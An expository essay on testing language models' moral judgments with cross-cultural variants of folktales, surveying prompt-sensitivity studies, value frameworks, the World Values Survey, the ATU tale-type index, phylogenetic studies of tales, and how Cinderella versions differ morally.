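# Using Variants of the Same Folktale Across Cultures to Test the Moral Judgments of Language Models

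## The proposed test and the ideas behind it

A folktale is a traditional story that people pass on by retelling it, and popular ones exist in many versions. Folklorists call a recurring plot a tale type and each recorded version of it a variant. Cinderella is the standard example. By the end of the nineteenth century, the British folklorist Marian Roalfe Cox had collected 345 variants of Cinderella and two closely related tales (Arčon, Robnik-Šikonja and Tratnik, 2025, *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs*).

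Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions from people in many countries. Researchers want to know whether a model judges the same conduct differently when the people involved seem to belong to a different culture. One proposal is to test this with variants of the same folktale from across cultures.

Two variants of Cinderella, one recorded in Germany and one in Slovenia, illustrate the test. In the summary that folklorists use, the stepmother goes to the ball and leaves the girl at home with an impossible chore. The girl finishes it with the help of birds, gets fine clothes from a supernatural helper, and goes to the ball without telling anyone who she is. The tester gives a model the German text and asks it to rate her decision to go, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), then does the same with the Slovene text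 in a new conversation. If the German heroine averaged 9 over many repetitions and the Slovene heroine 6, the argument would be that the gap must come from the culture because the plot is the same.

Everything in the proposal hangs on that last step.

### Language models, prompts and personas

A language model computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. To write an answer, it picks a next piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which developers feed the model an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing (its training data) and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and also shapes how it talks about right and wrong.

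A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. The model uses every word of the prompt to calculate its answer, so two prompts that a person would call equivalent can lead to different answers. Repeating the same prompt can also produce different answers, because most chatbots pick their words partly at random.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how much this matters for moral questions. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) assign the blame, then edited the posts and asked again. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. This is about how often the models gave different verdicts when shown the same post twice (4% to 13%,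 depending on the model). Retelling the same quarrel from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

The layout of the question mattered about as much. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system message, a separate slot for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were hardly more consistent, changing 19.4% of their verdicts overall. All these models are now old, and newer ones may be more stable, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva's explanation does not depend on a particular model. They suggest that a chatty first-person account and a formal third-person one can contain the same moral facts but resemble very different parts of the training data.

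Two variants of a folktale differ in far more than point of view. One may be a plain, one-page transcript of a villager's telling, and the other a polished literary tale with asides to the reader. Their ratings will probably differ somewhat even if culture has no effect.

Another way to introduce culture is to use a persona prompt, which asks the model to answer as a particular kind of person. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) defines the technique as steering a model to match a given social group or individual, and a review of prompts from 47 papers found that they vary mainly in how they assign the role and which words they use to signal the group. The description can be as short as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male", an example from *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026). In a folktale test, the experimenter could use a single text of Cinderella and ask the model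 to judge it first as a reader from Egypt and then as a reader from Brazil.

Asking a model to play a reader from a particular culture has the advantage of leaving the story's wording unchanged. But if the model lowers its rating when it plays an Egyptian reader, that shows how it portrays Egyptians, which may have little to do with how it treats an Egyptian story when it isn't playing a role.

### Two vocabularies for values

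A rating of 6 doesn't show the reasons behind it. Researchers usually describe those reasons using one of two frameworks from psychology.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed from 2004 onwards, starts from the observation that moralities differ a great deal between cultures and yet keep returning to the same themes. The explanation it offers is that people share a few innate sources of moral intuition, on which each culture builds its own virtues, stories and institutions. The original version has five:

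- **Care**: dislike of others' suffering, which underlies kindness and nurturance.
- **Fairness**: concern for reciprocity, justice and rights.
- **Loyalty**: commitment to one's group, including self-sacrifice for it.
- **Authority**: respect for legitimate leaders and for tradition.
- **Purity**: aversion to contamination, of the body or of what people hold sacred.

In 2023 the theory's developers split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit), so recent work may list six foundations. The theory describes what people moralise about, not what they ought to moralise about.

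The foundations can lead to different judgments of Cinderella's trip to the ball. A reader who gives weight to care and fairness sees a mistreated girl taking a pleasure that her stepsisters get without effort, while one who gives weight to authority may notice that she goes behind the back of the woman who runs the household. If a model stressed fairness for the German text and authority for the Slovene one, that would be more informative than the difference between 9 and 6 alone.

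The other framework covers more than morality. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and guide people's lives. He distinguishes ten values by the kind of goal and arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, pursuing personal success can get in the way of helping a friend.

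| Region of the circle | Values, with the goal of each |
| --- | --- |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (status, and control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs and religion) |
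| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism (pleasure for oneself), shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports that samples from 67 nations fit this structure. Researchers in 18 countries also added values they thought the list had missed, but these fit under the existing ten.

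According to this theory, people everywhere recognise the ten values but rank them differently. The rankings still have a good deal in common, with benevolence usually near the top and power near the bottom. *Lessons Without Borders* (Wu and Piper, 2026) cites earlier research in which cultures differed mainly in how strongly they endorsed the less popular values. A test that detected only the popular values could therefore miss most of the differences between cultures.

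Schwartz also distinguishes values, which are abstract, from attitudes and norms, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. A model's rating of a girl's trip to a ball concerns a specific action, so it would take many such judgments, about many kinds of conduct, to support a statement about the model's values.

### The World Values Survey

If the model rates the two heroines differently, the experimenter needs human data to check whether the difference resembles anything in the views of actual Germans and Slovenes. The usual source is the World Values Survey, which has put a standard questionnaire to representative national samples since 1981 and covered almost 120 societies in its first seven waves. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, had 93,728 respondents in 64 countries. *On the Alignment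 of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) counts 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and more than 50 translations of the questionnaire. An eighth wave started in January 2024, with interviews planned into 2026, according to the Institute for Social Research's *World Values Survey (WVS)*.

The part closest to a folktale test is a set of questions about whether particular actions are justifiable. Respondents rate each action from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable", the same scale as in the Cinderella example. EMERGE's *World Values Survey Wave 6 2010-2012*, an entry in a catalogue of survey measures, lists fourteen actions, including stealing property, accepting a bribe, divorce, a man beating his wife, and violence against other people.

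Answers can differ sharply even between countries that people often group together. In the seventh-wave file for the United States, 52.6% of respondents rated violence against other people as never justifiable (IHSN's *World Values Survey*, 2024), compared with 85.2% in the German file (IHSN's *World Values Survey*, 2023). These percentages come from unweighted case counts, so they aren't population estimates, but a gap of more than thirty points is a reason not to treat "Western values" as one thing.

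To compare a model with a population, researchers ask the model the survey's questions and measure how far its answers are from the human ones, using either the average answer or the whole spread of answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) calls the survey probably the most comprehensive standardised resource for this purpose. It also warns about the limits of current methods and cites evidence that survey data alone may not be enough to adapt a model to a culture.

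A more basic difficulty is that survey respondents rate theft in general, while a folktale presents a particular thief, usually hungry, robbing a particular victim, usually rich and unpleasant. Even in a country where nearly everyone rejects stealing, many people may side with that thief. The survey can therefore give a rough idea of where populations differ, but it cannot supply the expected rating for any one tale. Getting that rating would require asking people from each culture to read and rate the variants.

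### What a tale teaches and what a model judges

It is easy to run together three different questions about a story and a model:

1. What does the tale teach?
2. What does the model say the tale teaches?
3. What does the model itself judge to be right or wrong?

The first question is about the tale's stance, the attitude the story takes to an act, for example by rewarding or punishing it. Cinderella marries the prince, so the tale's stance toward her is plainly favorable. The second is about the story's moral, a short general lesson, and a single story can support several. Wu and Piper use Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which a hard-working ant refuses to share its food. One reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share. Only the third question, which here is whether the ant did wrong, asks for a moral judgment.

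A model might correctly report that a tale teaches obedience to parents and still rate the disobedient daughter's conduct as justified. If an experimenter asks for the lesson of each variant and gets different answers, the variants may teach different things, in which case the model has read both well. The folktale proposal is about moral judgment, so the prompt has to ask about the conduct itself.

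Even when the model is asked the right question, the tale's stance remains in the text. A story that rewards an act presents it as good, and this may influence the model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar effect with Reddit posts. When they added a remark that other people blamed the narrator, without changing the events, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. When they had narrators insist on their own innocence, blame also rose, by 1.9 points. A wedding at the end of a fairy tale is a different kind of cue from a remark about other people's opinions, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

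### The attraction of variants, and the main worry

Most tests of cultural framing (anything that signals a culture while the moral facts stay the same) use material that researchers made for the purpose. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, took more care than most with theirs. They point out that an American dilemma translated directly into Korean may still mention Thanksgiving. So they had a language model, Qwen3-32B, adapt English dilemmas to five other languages and their cultures, and had native speakers correct the results, replacing Amazon, for instance, with a Korean company such as Naver. This improved the dilemmas, but all of them were still based on English originals.

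Folktale variants need no such conversion. Tellers in each place have already adapted the story to their own food, houses, religion and family life, with no language model involved. The shared plot gives the experimenter a common basis for comparison, which an arbitrary pair of stories from two countries would not. There are also many variants. Arčon and colleagues worked with 77 Cinderella tales in English from around the world and 33 in Slovene, so a test would not have to depend on the quirks of two texts.

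No published study appears to have run the whole test, though several include part of it. Wu and Piper gave models and people the same stories in 14 languages, but asked for story morals and used summaries of novels. *MORABLES* (2025) pairs fables with their morals and leaves fables from diverse cultures to future work. In *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), models wrote stories from proverbs in 15 languages but did not judge anyone's conduct. Lee and colleagues asked for moral decisions on culturally adapted material, but did not use folktales. Arčon and colleagues used a model to detect elements of folktales, such as the slipper test.

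The main worry about the proposal is that variants may differ in what the characters do. In the Grimms' Cinderella the stepsisters cut pieces off their feet to fit the shoe, and in Charles Perrault's they only try to squeeze into it. Arčon and colleagues found that the variants they collected rarely matched the catalogue's definition of the type exactly. If the heroine lies in one variant and keeps quiet in the other, a model that rates her lower in the first may just be responding to the lie.

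Models' moral judgments do change with the morally relevant details of a story. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone, and then changed a morally relevant detail, for example by turning anonymous hostages into "your family". Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people in a smaller survey shifted in the same direction. Few would call that a bias, since people ordinarily take into account who is in danger. But if a model's judgments of two Cinderellas differed by that much, the difference would look just like an effect of culture to an experimenter who had not first checked that the two girls did the same thing, to the same people, for the same reasons.

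## What makes two tales variants of one type

Folklorists catalogue tales by plot to find a story among thousands of archived texts and trace how it travelled. They don't check whether two heroines did the same thing for the same reasons, because their work doesn't depend on it. Two tales with the same catalogue number may therefore be less alike than the folktale test requires. The size of the difference depends on how folklorists assign the numbers.

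### Types, variants and motifs

In *The Folktale*, the American folklorist Stith Thompson defined a type as "a traditional tale that has an independent existence". People can tell it as a complete story, and its meaning does not depend on any other tale. Some tellers may join it to another tale, but it counts as a type if others tell it alone. Charles Perrault's Cinderella and a transcript of a Slovene villager's telling are variants of the same type. The type itself is only a description of what its variants share.

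Folklorists recognise a type by its motifs. Alyami and Finlayson (2026), in *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*, quote Thompson's definition of a motif as "the smallest element in a tale having a power to persist ...". Thompson thought an element had to be striking to persist, so a cruel stepmother qualifies but a trip to the market does not. Most motifs are single incidents, but some are characters or background details, such as a magic object or a strange custom.

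A type can have many motifs or only one. According to Arčon and colleagues, Thompson admitted that somewhat more than half of the types in the catalogue consist of a single motif. Two variants of such a type may share only one memorable incident. This has an advantage for a tester, though, because a fable with one incident has fewer places where its variants can diverge than a tale with many, such as Cinderella.

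### The catalogue and its entry for Cinderella

The Finnish folklorist Antti Aarne published the first version of the catalogue, which covered European tales, in 1910. Thompson translated it into English and enlarged it in 1928, then revised it in 1961. The German folklorist Hans-Jörg Uther published the current version in 2004. Folklorists call it the ATU index, after the three men. Uther rewrote descriptions he found hasty or imprecise, added tales from eastern and southern Europe, and removed tales known from only one ethnic group.

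The index now covers more than 2,000 types from over 200 societies (da Silva and Tehrani, 2016, *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*). Animal tales are numbered 1 to 299, tales of magic 300 to 749, and jokes and anecdotes from 1200. Uther removed the purely local tales, so the remaining plots are ones that crossed borders. The index therefore probably includes few tales about conduct that only one culture tells stories about, although moral differences might be largest there.

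Type 510 covers Cinderella and her relatives, and 510A is Cinderella proper. The entry is a plot summary of about ten sentences, with codes in brackets for the motifs:

| Part of the plot | Motifs in the 510A entry |
| --- | --- |
| The heroine at home | S31 cruel stepmother; L55 stepdaughter heroine |
| The impossible chore | B450 helpful birds |
| The fine clothes | D1050.1 clothes produced by magic; N815 fairy as helper; D815.1 magic object received from mother; D842.1 magic object found on mother's grave; E323.2 dead mother returns to help |
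| The ball or church | N711.6 prince sees heroine at ball; N711.4 prince sees maiden at church; C761.3 she must leave before a certain hour |
| The flight | R221 heroine's threefold flight from the ball; F823.2 glass shoes |
| The search | H36.1 slipper test; K1911.3.3.1 false bride's mutilated feet |

The codes come from a second reference work, Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, which lists 46,248 motifs and sub-motifs under 23 letters. The letter gives the subject, and the digits narrow it. K stands for deceptions, K1910 for impostors in marriage, and K1911.3.3.1 for the false bride who cuts her feet to fit the shoe.

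After the summary, the entry names twelve other types whose episodes tellers often combine with Cinderella, and then gives a long list of variants and scholarly literature.

Some of the fifteen motifs are alternatives. The clothes come from a supernatural being or from a tree on the mother's grave, and the heroine goes to a ball or to church, so hardly any tale will contain all fifteen. There is also no code for the act that the tester in the running example asks about. The summary mentions that Cinderella goes to the ball unrecognised, but gives no code for it. Two variants could therefore match on every motif even if one heroine disobeys an explicit order and the other merely slips out.

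Scholars have made hundreds of other motif indices for particular regions and peoples. Alyami and Finlayson name indices for Polynesia, Japan, early Ireland and the Talmudic literature, among others. Hasan El-Shamy's work on Arab traditions largely follows Thompson's scheme but adds categories for cultural, social and psychological content. His motifs include a taboo on eating with the left hand and a rule that nobody of low rank sits while addressing a superior. Motifs about rules of conduct like these are more useful for a moral test than motifs about objects such as glass shoes. The Russian scholar Yuri Berezkin has built a catalogue of motifs from peoples across the world, which economists have since used to measure values.

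### Four complaints about the index

The oldest complaint about the index is that its types overlap. In the 1920s the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp objected that sorting tales this way requires choosing which features matter most, so tales that share many motifs can get different numbers and very different tales can get the same one. The American folklorist Alan Dundes added that the index lists a story twice if some versions have animal characters and others have human ones. A tester who relies on the numbers will therefore miss some good matches and accept some bad ones.

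Tellers also mix types. The Danish folklorist Bengt Holbek argued that the index fits poorly with what collectors found in the field, where storytellers often combined several types in one tale. Each added episode brings its own actions to judge. If a teller joins Cinderella to type 327A, the type of Hansel and Gretel, the heroine may have pushed a witch into an oven before the Cinderella story begins, and a model that reads the whole text will take that into account when judging her.

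A third complaint is that the index centers on Europe. Arčon and colleagues point out that the 510A summary closely follows the Cinderella in the 1812 first edition of the Grimms' tales. The Grimms' version is an odd standard for an oral tradition, since they reworked the tales they published. Thompson conceded that an accurate title for the whole index would mention only Europe, West Asia and the lands that their peoples settled.

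This bias matters more to the folktale test than to most uses of the index. Variants from cultures farther from the Grimms' home tend to fit the summary less well, so a model that rates the heroines of those variants differently may be responding to the poorer fit.

Finally, Thompson left out much of the sexual and "obscene" material that collectors had recorded. Dundes called this "excessive prudery", and the folklorist Joseph Goodwin wrote in 1995 that the type and motif indexes still largely excluded homosexuality. Opinion about sexual conduct differs widely between countries, so it would be an obvious subject for a test of cultural framing. But a tester can't use the codes to find such tales or to confirm that two variants treat sex alike.

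Dundes, who made several of these criticisms, still counted the two indexes among the "most valuable tools" that folklorists have. The indexes are useful for finding tales to compare, but someone then has to read the tales.

### Tales with common ancestors

Aarne and Thompson belonged to the historic-geographic school, which held that variants of a tale are alike because they descend from one original. The tale was first told in one place, on this view, and then spread through inheritance, trade, migration and conquest, changing to suit local norms. *How oral traditions develop* (2025) describes how the school inferred a tale's homeland and original form from the geographical pattern of its variants, often assuming that later changes had spoiled a pure original. Few scholars still hold that assumption, but researchers have returned to the idea of descent with better methods.

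Biologists use computer programs to reconstruct the family tree of a group of species from the traits they share, and the same programs work on stories. The researcher lists plot traits and records which ones each tale has. A program then searches for the tree that explains the pattern with the fewest changes in traits. To estimate how reliable each branch is, the researcher repeats the search on many random resamples of the traits and counts how often the branch appears.

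*The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood* (Tehrani, 2013) compares 58 tales from 33 populations using 72 plot traits. The Aarne-Thompson-Uther (ATU) index separates Little Red Riding Hood (ATU 333), in which a villain attacks one girl at her grandmother's house, from The Wolf and the Kids (ATU 123), in which a villain attacks several young animals in their own home. This distinction works in Europe but not elsewhere. In most of the African tales, the victim is a human girl, as in ATU 333, but the villain comes to her own home, as in ATU 123. In the East Asian tale of the Tiger Grandmother, the victims are usually human siblings.

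Tehrani found that the two types are real families. The 333 branch appeared in 62% of the resampled searches and the 123 branch in 49%, and two other methods gave the same groups. The African tales grouped with The Wolf and the Kids (123), except for an Ibo tale from Nigeria, which its collector had already taken for a translation of the western story. The East Asian tales formed a third group, probably a blend of the other two, since support for the split between 333 and 123 rose from 62% to 83% when Tehrani removed them.

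This is good evidence against the view that oral tales are too fluid to classify, but it doesn't show that tales in the same family have the same moral content. Those in the Little Red Riding Hood family clearly don't. In Perrault's version, the wolf eats an unsuspecting child. In many tellings of the oral Story of Grandmother, the girl sees through the villain's disguise and escapes by asking to go outside to the toilet. In a third branch, a girl named Catterinella eats the cakes she was carrying to her aunt or uncle and replaces them with donkey dung. The relative, a witch or werewolf, comes at night and devours her. A model that blames Catterinella more than Perrault's heroine is responding to a real difference in what the two girls did.

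The Cinderella tales are a less tidy family. In *Cinderella's Family Tree*, Sakamoto Martini, Kendal and Tehrani (2023) compared 266 versions from a sample that they say has a strong Eurocentric bias. They divided the plot into 74 slots, each a character or an action that moves the story forward, then listed what fills each slot in different versions. One slot holds the object that identifies the heroine, which may be a shoe, glove, jewel or ring. A shoe can be glass, satin or silver. They recorded 237 traits in all.

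They used these traits to test the Swedish folklorist Anna Birgitta Rooth's 1951 classification, which distinguishes five types. The ATU's 510A mixes two of them. One is the familiar plot with the magical helper and the ball. In the other, a magical animal helps the heroine, her persecutors kill it, and a tree that bears fine clothes grows from its bones. The story then continues with the ball and the shoe.

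The family-tree method produced little evidence that the five types are separate lineages, and it scattered both 510A types across many small branches. Methods that allow a tale to have several ancestors did better, recovering most of Rooth's groups. Their results suggest that the version with the animal is a hybrid, which tellers probably created more than once in different regions. On a scale from 0 (a clean tree) to 1 (a complete tangle), the Cinderella tales scored 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Tehrani's tales. Sakamoto Martini and colleagues suggest that the Cinderella types share so many slots that a storyteller can easily fill a slot in one type with material from another.

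The slots let a tester match variants more precisely than the type number does, but the tester still has to judge whether a difference in a slot matters morally. A ring can replace a shoe without changing anyone's conduct, but a stepmother who hands out chores is a very different wrongdoer from a father who wants to marry his daughter, who is the persecutor in a neighbouring type.

### How much of the variation is cultural

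A study of another tale, The Kind and the Unkind Girls, suggests that variants do not differ mostly by culture, so a few from each country may not be enough. In this tale, a girl who helps those she meets is rewarded, and a rude or greedy girl comes to grief. Ross, Greenhill and Atkinson (2013), in *Population structure and cultural geography of a folktale in Europe*, analysed 700 variants from 31 European populations, which they defined by language and ethnicity. Geographic distance and group membership each independently affected how much two versions differed.

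Lee (2013) describes the study's results in *Humans Swap DNA More Readily Than They Swap Stories*, a National Geographic report. Two versions of the tale from places 10 kilometres apart but on opposite sides of a group boundary differed as much as two versions from places 100 kilometres apart within one group. Culture therefore affects the tale, but only about 9% of the variation lay between groups. That is high compared with genetic variation in Europe, where the figure is below 1%, but about 91% of the variation in the tale was still among tellers of the same group.

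So a tester who compares one French and one German variant will mostly find differences that could just as easily occur between two German variants. The 9% comes from one tale on one continent, and the share may be larger between, say, Norway and Vietnam. Even so, the figure is a strong reason to use many variants from each culture.

Commenting on the study in Scientific American's *Genes Mix Faster Than Folk Tales*, Uther said that a plot can stay the same while characters and other attributes change to match the region, as the folktale proposal assumes. But he was "a little bit skeptical" about comparing variants without regard to their historical context and how people performed them. A printed text leaves out the teller's tone and the audience's laughter, either of which could turn apparent praise of a trickster into mockery.

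Some regional differences have little to do with values. *Biogeographical distributions of trickster animals* (2024) found that a trickster animal rarely appears in the folklore of places where the real animal doesn't live. Climate may therefore explain why the cunning hero is a fox in one variant and a different animal in another.

### Galton's problem

Variants that descend from one another resemble each other because of that descent, so they aren't statistically independent evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who raised the point about societies in general. *Parasites and politics* explains that traits from a common source are duplicate copies of one original, so a researcher can't count each copy as a separate outcome of some cause.

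Neighbours pose a similar difficulty, since they share many traits regardless of ancestry. *Neighbours and relatives* (2023) gives the example of a correlation between a country's Nobel prizes and its number of IKEA stores. Both are common in northern Europe, so including several countries from that region makes the link look well supported. The same caution applies to any comparison of countries, because nations "are not statistically independent data points" (*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, 2023).

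Folktales are passed down in this way over very long periods. Da Silva and Tehrani recorded which of 275 tales of magic occur in 50 populations that speak Indo-European languages, and compared the pattern with the family tree of those languages. They traced four tales, including The Smith and the Devil, to the common ancestor of the language family.

Suppose a tester compares 30 European Cinderellas with 30 from East Asia, and a model rates the European heroines higher. If one early European teller made the heroine more patient and later tellers copied the change, all 30 European variants may have inherited it. The tester would then be explaining a single change, even though it appears in 30 texts.

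A standard formula shows how quickly such likeness uses up a sample. If the ratings of any two variants in a group have a correlation of r, then n variants carry as much information about the group's average as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Thirty variants with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective sample size of about 4.4. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1.9. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally similar, which isn't true of any real family of tales, and nobody appears to have measured the correlation for a model's ratings of folktales. Even so, a thirty-first close relative of the Grimms' text would clearly add very little, and a variant from a separate branch would add more.

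Repeating the same prompt doesn't help with this either, because it makes the rating of each text more precise without adding independent texts.

### How computers match tales

Someone who wants hundreds of matched variants can't read them all closely, so researchers have tried to automate the matching. The early programs mostly counted words. In 2013 Dong Nguyen and colleagues assigned Dutch folktales to types by comparing each new tale with tales of known type. The comparison used shared vocabulary, with more weight on rare words, and simple statements of who did what to whom. Their method easily beat the basic ones they compared it with.

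For a decade, word counts remained hard to beat as a way of classifying tales. In *Evaluating and Adapting Large Language Models to Represent Folktales in Low-Resource Languages*, Meaney, Alex and Lamb (2024) sorted Irish and Scottish Gaelic tales into four broad classes (animal tales, tales of magic, other ordinary tales, and jokes). They used an older and much smaller kind of language model than those behind today's chatbots. The best model scored 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, after extra training on folktales and a change that let it read longer texts. A simple classifier that used only word counts scored 0.68 and took seconds to train. Always guessing the most common class scored 0.25.

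These results are too old to show what current models can do. They also concern an easier question than the folktale test raises, since someone who knows only that a tale is a joke or a tale of magic knows little about who did what in it.

Arčon and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 Preview, an OpenAI model from 2025, about the plot directly. Each prompt contained one whole tale and a list of motifs, with no worked examples. The model had to answer yes or no for each motif and add a very short comment if the tale had the motif in a changed form.

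The model was first tested on the fifteen motifs of the 510A entry, using 13 English-language variants that people had already annotated. It got 98% of the 195 decisions right, making about four mistakes. Its comments were also useful. For example, when it answered no to helpful birds, it might add that the helper was a cow.

They then ran the method on their whole collection, using the same English instructions for the English and Slovene tales. Of the 77 tales in English, 44 came from Europe, 18 from Asia, 11 from the Americas, three from Africa and, according to their list, one from Antarctica. Only three of the fifteen motifs were common in these tales: the cruel stepmother (75%), the stepdaughter heroine (70%) and the slipper test (66%). Most of the others appeared in fewer than a third. This is partly because the entry lists alternatives, so a tale whose heroine goes to church usually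 lacks the motif of the ball. But a motif such as glass shoes is too specific to Perrault to define a worldwide type.

A program grouped the 77 tales by their motifs into two clusters. The larger one had 58 tales, mainly European and Asian, and featured the stepmother, the stepdaughter, the shoe test and the magic clothes. The other had 19 American, African and European tales, with no motif that most of them shared. Of the 33 Slovene tales, 29 fitted the larger cluster. This supports using German and Slovene variants in the folktale test but casts doubt on using pairs from more distant cultures.

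Replacing the fifteen motifs with fourteen broader ones, such as "cruel relatives" for the cruel stepmother, made the tales look more alike. Five of the broad motifs appeared in more than two thirds of the tales. A tester should be wary of this similarity, because describing any two stories vaguely enough makes them match. "Cruel relatives", for example, covers both a stepmother who assigns chores and a father who threatens incest.

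The model also took the wording of motifs literally. "Clothes produced by magic" and "magic clothes" gave different results, and Arčon and colleagues had to specify that "flight" meant a hurried escape. When they instead grouped the tales by the overall similarity of their texts, they got 26 small clusters that differed considerably from the groups based on motifs, so tales with similar texts often did not have similar plots.

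The accuracy check has two gaps. The 13 annotated tales were all in English, so the 98% doesn't cover the Slovene ones. And the researchers already regarded every tale in the study as a Cinderella, so they didn't find out how often the method would mistake another story for one.

Alyami and Finlayson gave models a harder job, with less text to go on. They took 200 motifs from El-Shamy's index of the *Arabian Nights* and asked whether a given sentence expressed a given motif. Four annotators labelled 58,450 pairs of sentence and motif, and found the motif present in 2,670. The researchers then tested two small open models from 2024 on motifs that they had held back from training. The scores below are F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a model finds every instance and raises no false alarms:

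| Model | No examples in the prompt | A few examples | After training on the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Today's leading models are far more capable and would probably score higher, but they may still have more trouble with motifs that are expressed indirectly. The trained Llama model scored 0.90 when a sentence stated the motif plainly and 0.72 when it did so indirectly. Human annotators also agreed less on indirect expressions, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.85 on plain ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In one tale, a man imagines at length how he will grow rich by selling glass. The motif is "daydreaming", but the wording need not make that explicit. Motives in folktales are often implicit in the same way, and a moral judgment may depend on them.

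Alyami and Finlayson also show how incomplete a good index can be. El-Shamy lists 12 pages for the viper and its sub-motifs, but they found them in at least 175 places in the text. A tale may therefore contain a motif that the index doesn't list for it.

### Where the texts come from

The ATU index is a book of summaries and references, so a tester has to find the tales elsewhere. Many are in undigitised archives or in old printed collections that are hard to obtain. The most convenient online sources are collections in English that group tales by type. Arčon and colleagues began with 17 tales that the University of Missouri's libraries list under 510A, and added others from sources such as the pages of D. L. Ashliman at the University of Pittsburgh.

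The largest such set in the studies above has 1,518 English texts under 182 types, or about eight per type. Johan Eklund and colleagues used it in 2023 to train a tale-type classifier. The set covers less than a tenth of the types in the index, and eight texts per type are few, given that some may be related to each other.

Collections in the original languages can be much bigger. Meaney and colleagues worked with 4,692 Irish and Scottish Gaelic tales, which their project had digitized from handwritten transcripts. All 2,091 Irish tales had ATU numbers, but only about 450 of the 2,601 Scottish ones did. Men told about 83% of the tales for which the archives record the teller's gender. A model tested on "Irish" variants from this source would be responding to stories told to collectors mostly by men, largely in the middle of the twentieth century.

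English translations let a tester keep the language constant, but the translator's choices become another variable. Alyami and Finlayson had to match Richard Burton's 1885 translation of the *Arabian Nights* with a modern one, and print a line from each. In Burton's version, someone is to go "on foot to the bazar and buy me certain especial stuffs", while in the modern one the errand is "to go to market to buy some material". The errand and its culture of origin are the same, but only Burton's wording signals the Middle East. If a model judged the two passages differently, the cause would be the translator's choice of words.

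## How moral content changes between versions of Cinderella

SurLaLune, a website about fairy tales, describes the Cinderella type as always centring on a kind heroine who suffers at the hands of her family. Most versions fit that description, but they differ widely in what the heroine and her family do to each other. One heroine finds her stepsisters noble husbands, while another tricks her stepsister into a cauldron of boiling water.

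### Six versions

The Chinese scholar Duan Chengshi wrote down the story of Ye Xian around 850, as told by a servant from the far south. *Asian Origins of Cinderella* (Beauchamp, 2010) reprints Arthur Waley's English translation. Ye Xian raises a fish, which her stepmother kills and serves for dinner. A man from the sky tells her to keep the bones and pray to them for whatever she wants. She goes to a festival in a cloak of kingfisher feathers, loses a gold shoe, and becomes the chief wife of an island king. Soon afterwards, "flying stones" kill the stepmother and stepsister. The story doesn't say where the stones came from. The neighbours feel sorry for the two women and bury them in what they call the Tomb of the Distressed Women, where men later pray for wives.

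Giambattista Basile's *La Gatta Cenerentola*, published in Naples in 1634, begins with the heroine murdering her stepmother. Zezolla hates her stepmother and adores her governess. At the governess's suggestion, she slams the lid of a chest on the stepmother's neck. Her father then marries the governess, who reveals six daughters of her own and sends Zezolla to work in the kitchen. The story continues with the familiar magic clothes, feast and lost shoe. At the end the stepsisters go home sick with envy, but nobody harms them.

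Charles Perrault's *Cinderella; or, The Little Glass Slipper*, published in French in 1697, has the gentlest ending. The stepsisters throw themselves at Cinderella's feet and beg her pardon. She forgives them "with all her heart", gives them rooms in the palace and matches them with two lords. Perrault added two morals, one about the value of graciousness and the other about the need for a helpful godparent. Neither mentions forgiveness, so a model could report both morals correctly and still omit that Cinderella forgives her stepsisters.

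The Grimms published seven editions of their tales between 1812 and 1857, and the last "barely resembled the first", according to Humanities' *How the Grimm Brothers Saved the Fairy Tale* (2015). In both the first and the last, the stepsisters cut their feet to fit the shoe, and doves expose them by calling out that there is blood in the shoe. The stepsisters suffer nothing further in the 1812 edition, but in the 1857 edition the doves also peck out their eyes at the wedding, which the narrator calls a punishment for their wickedness and falsehood.

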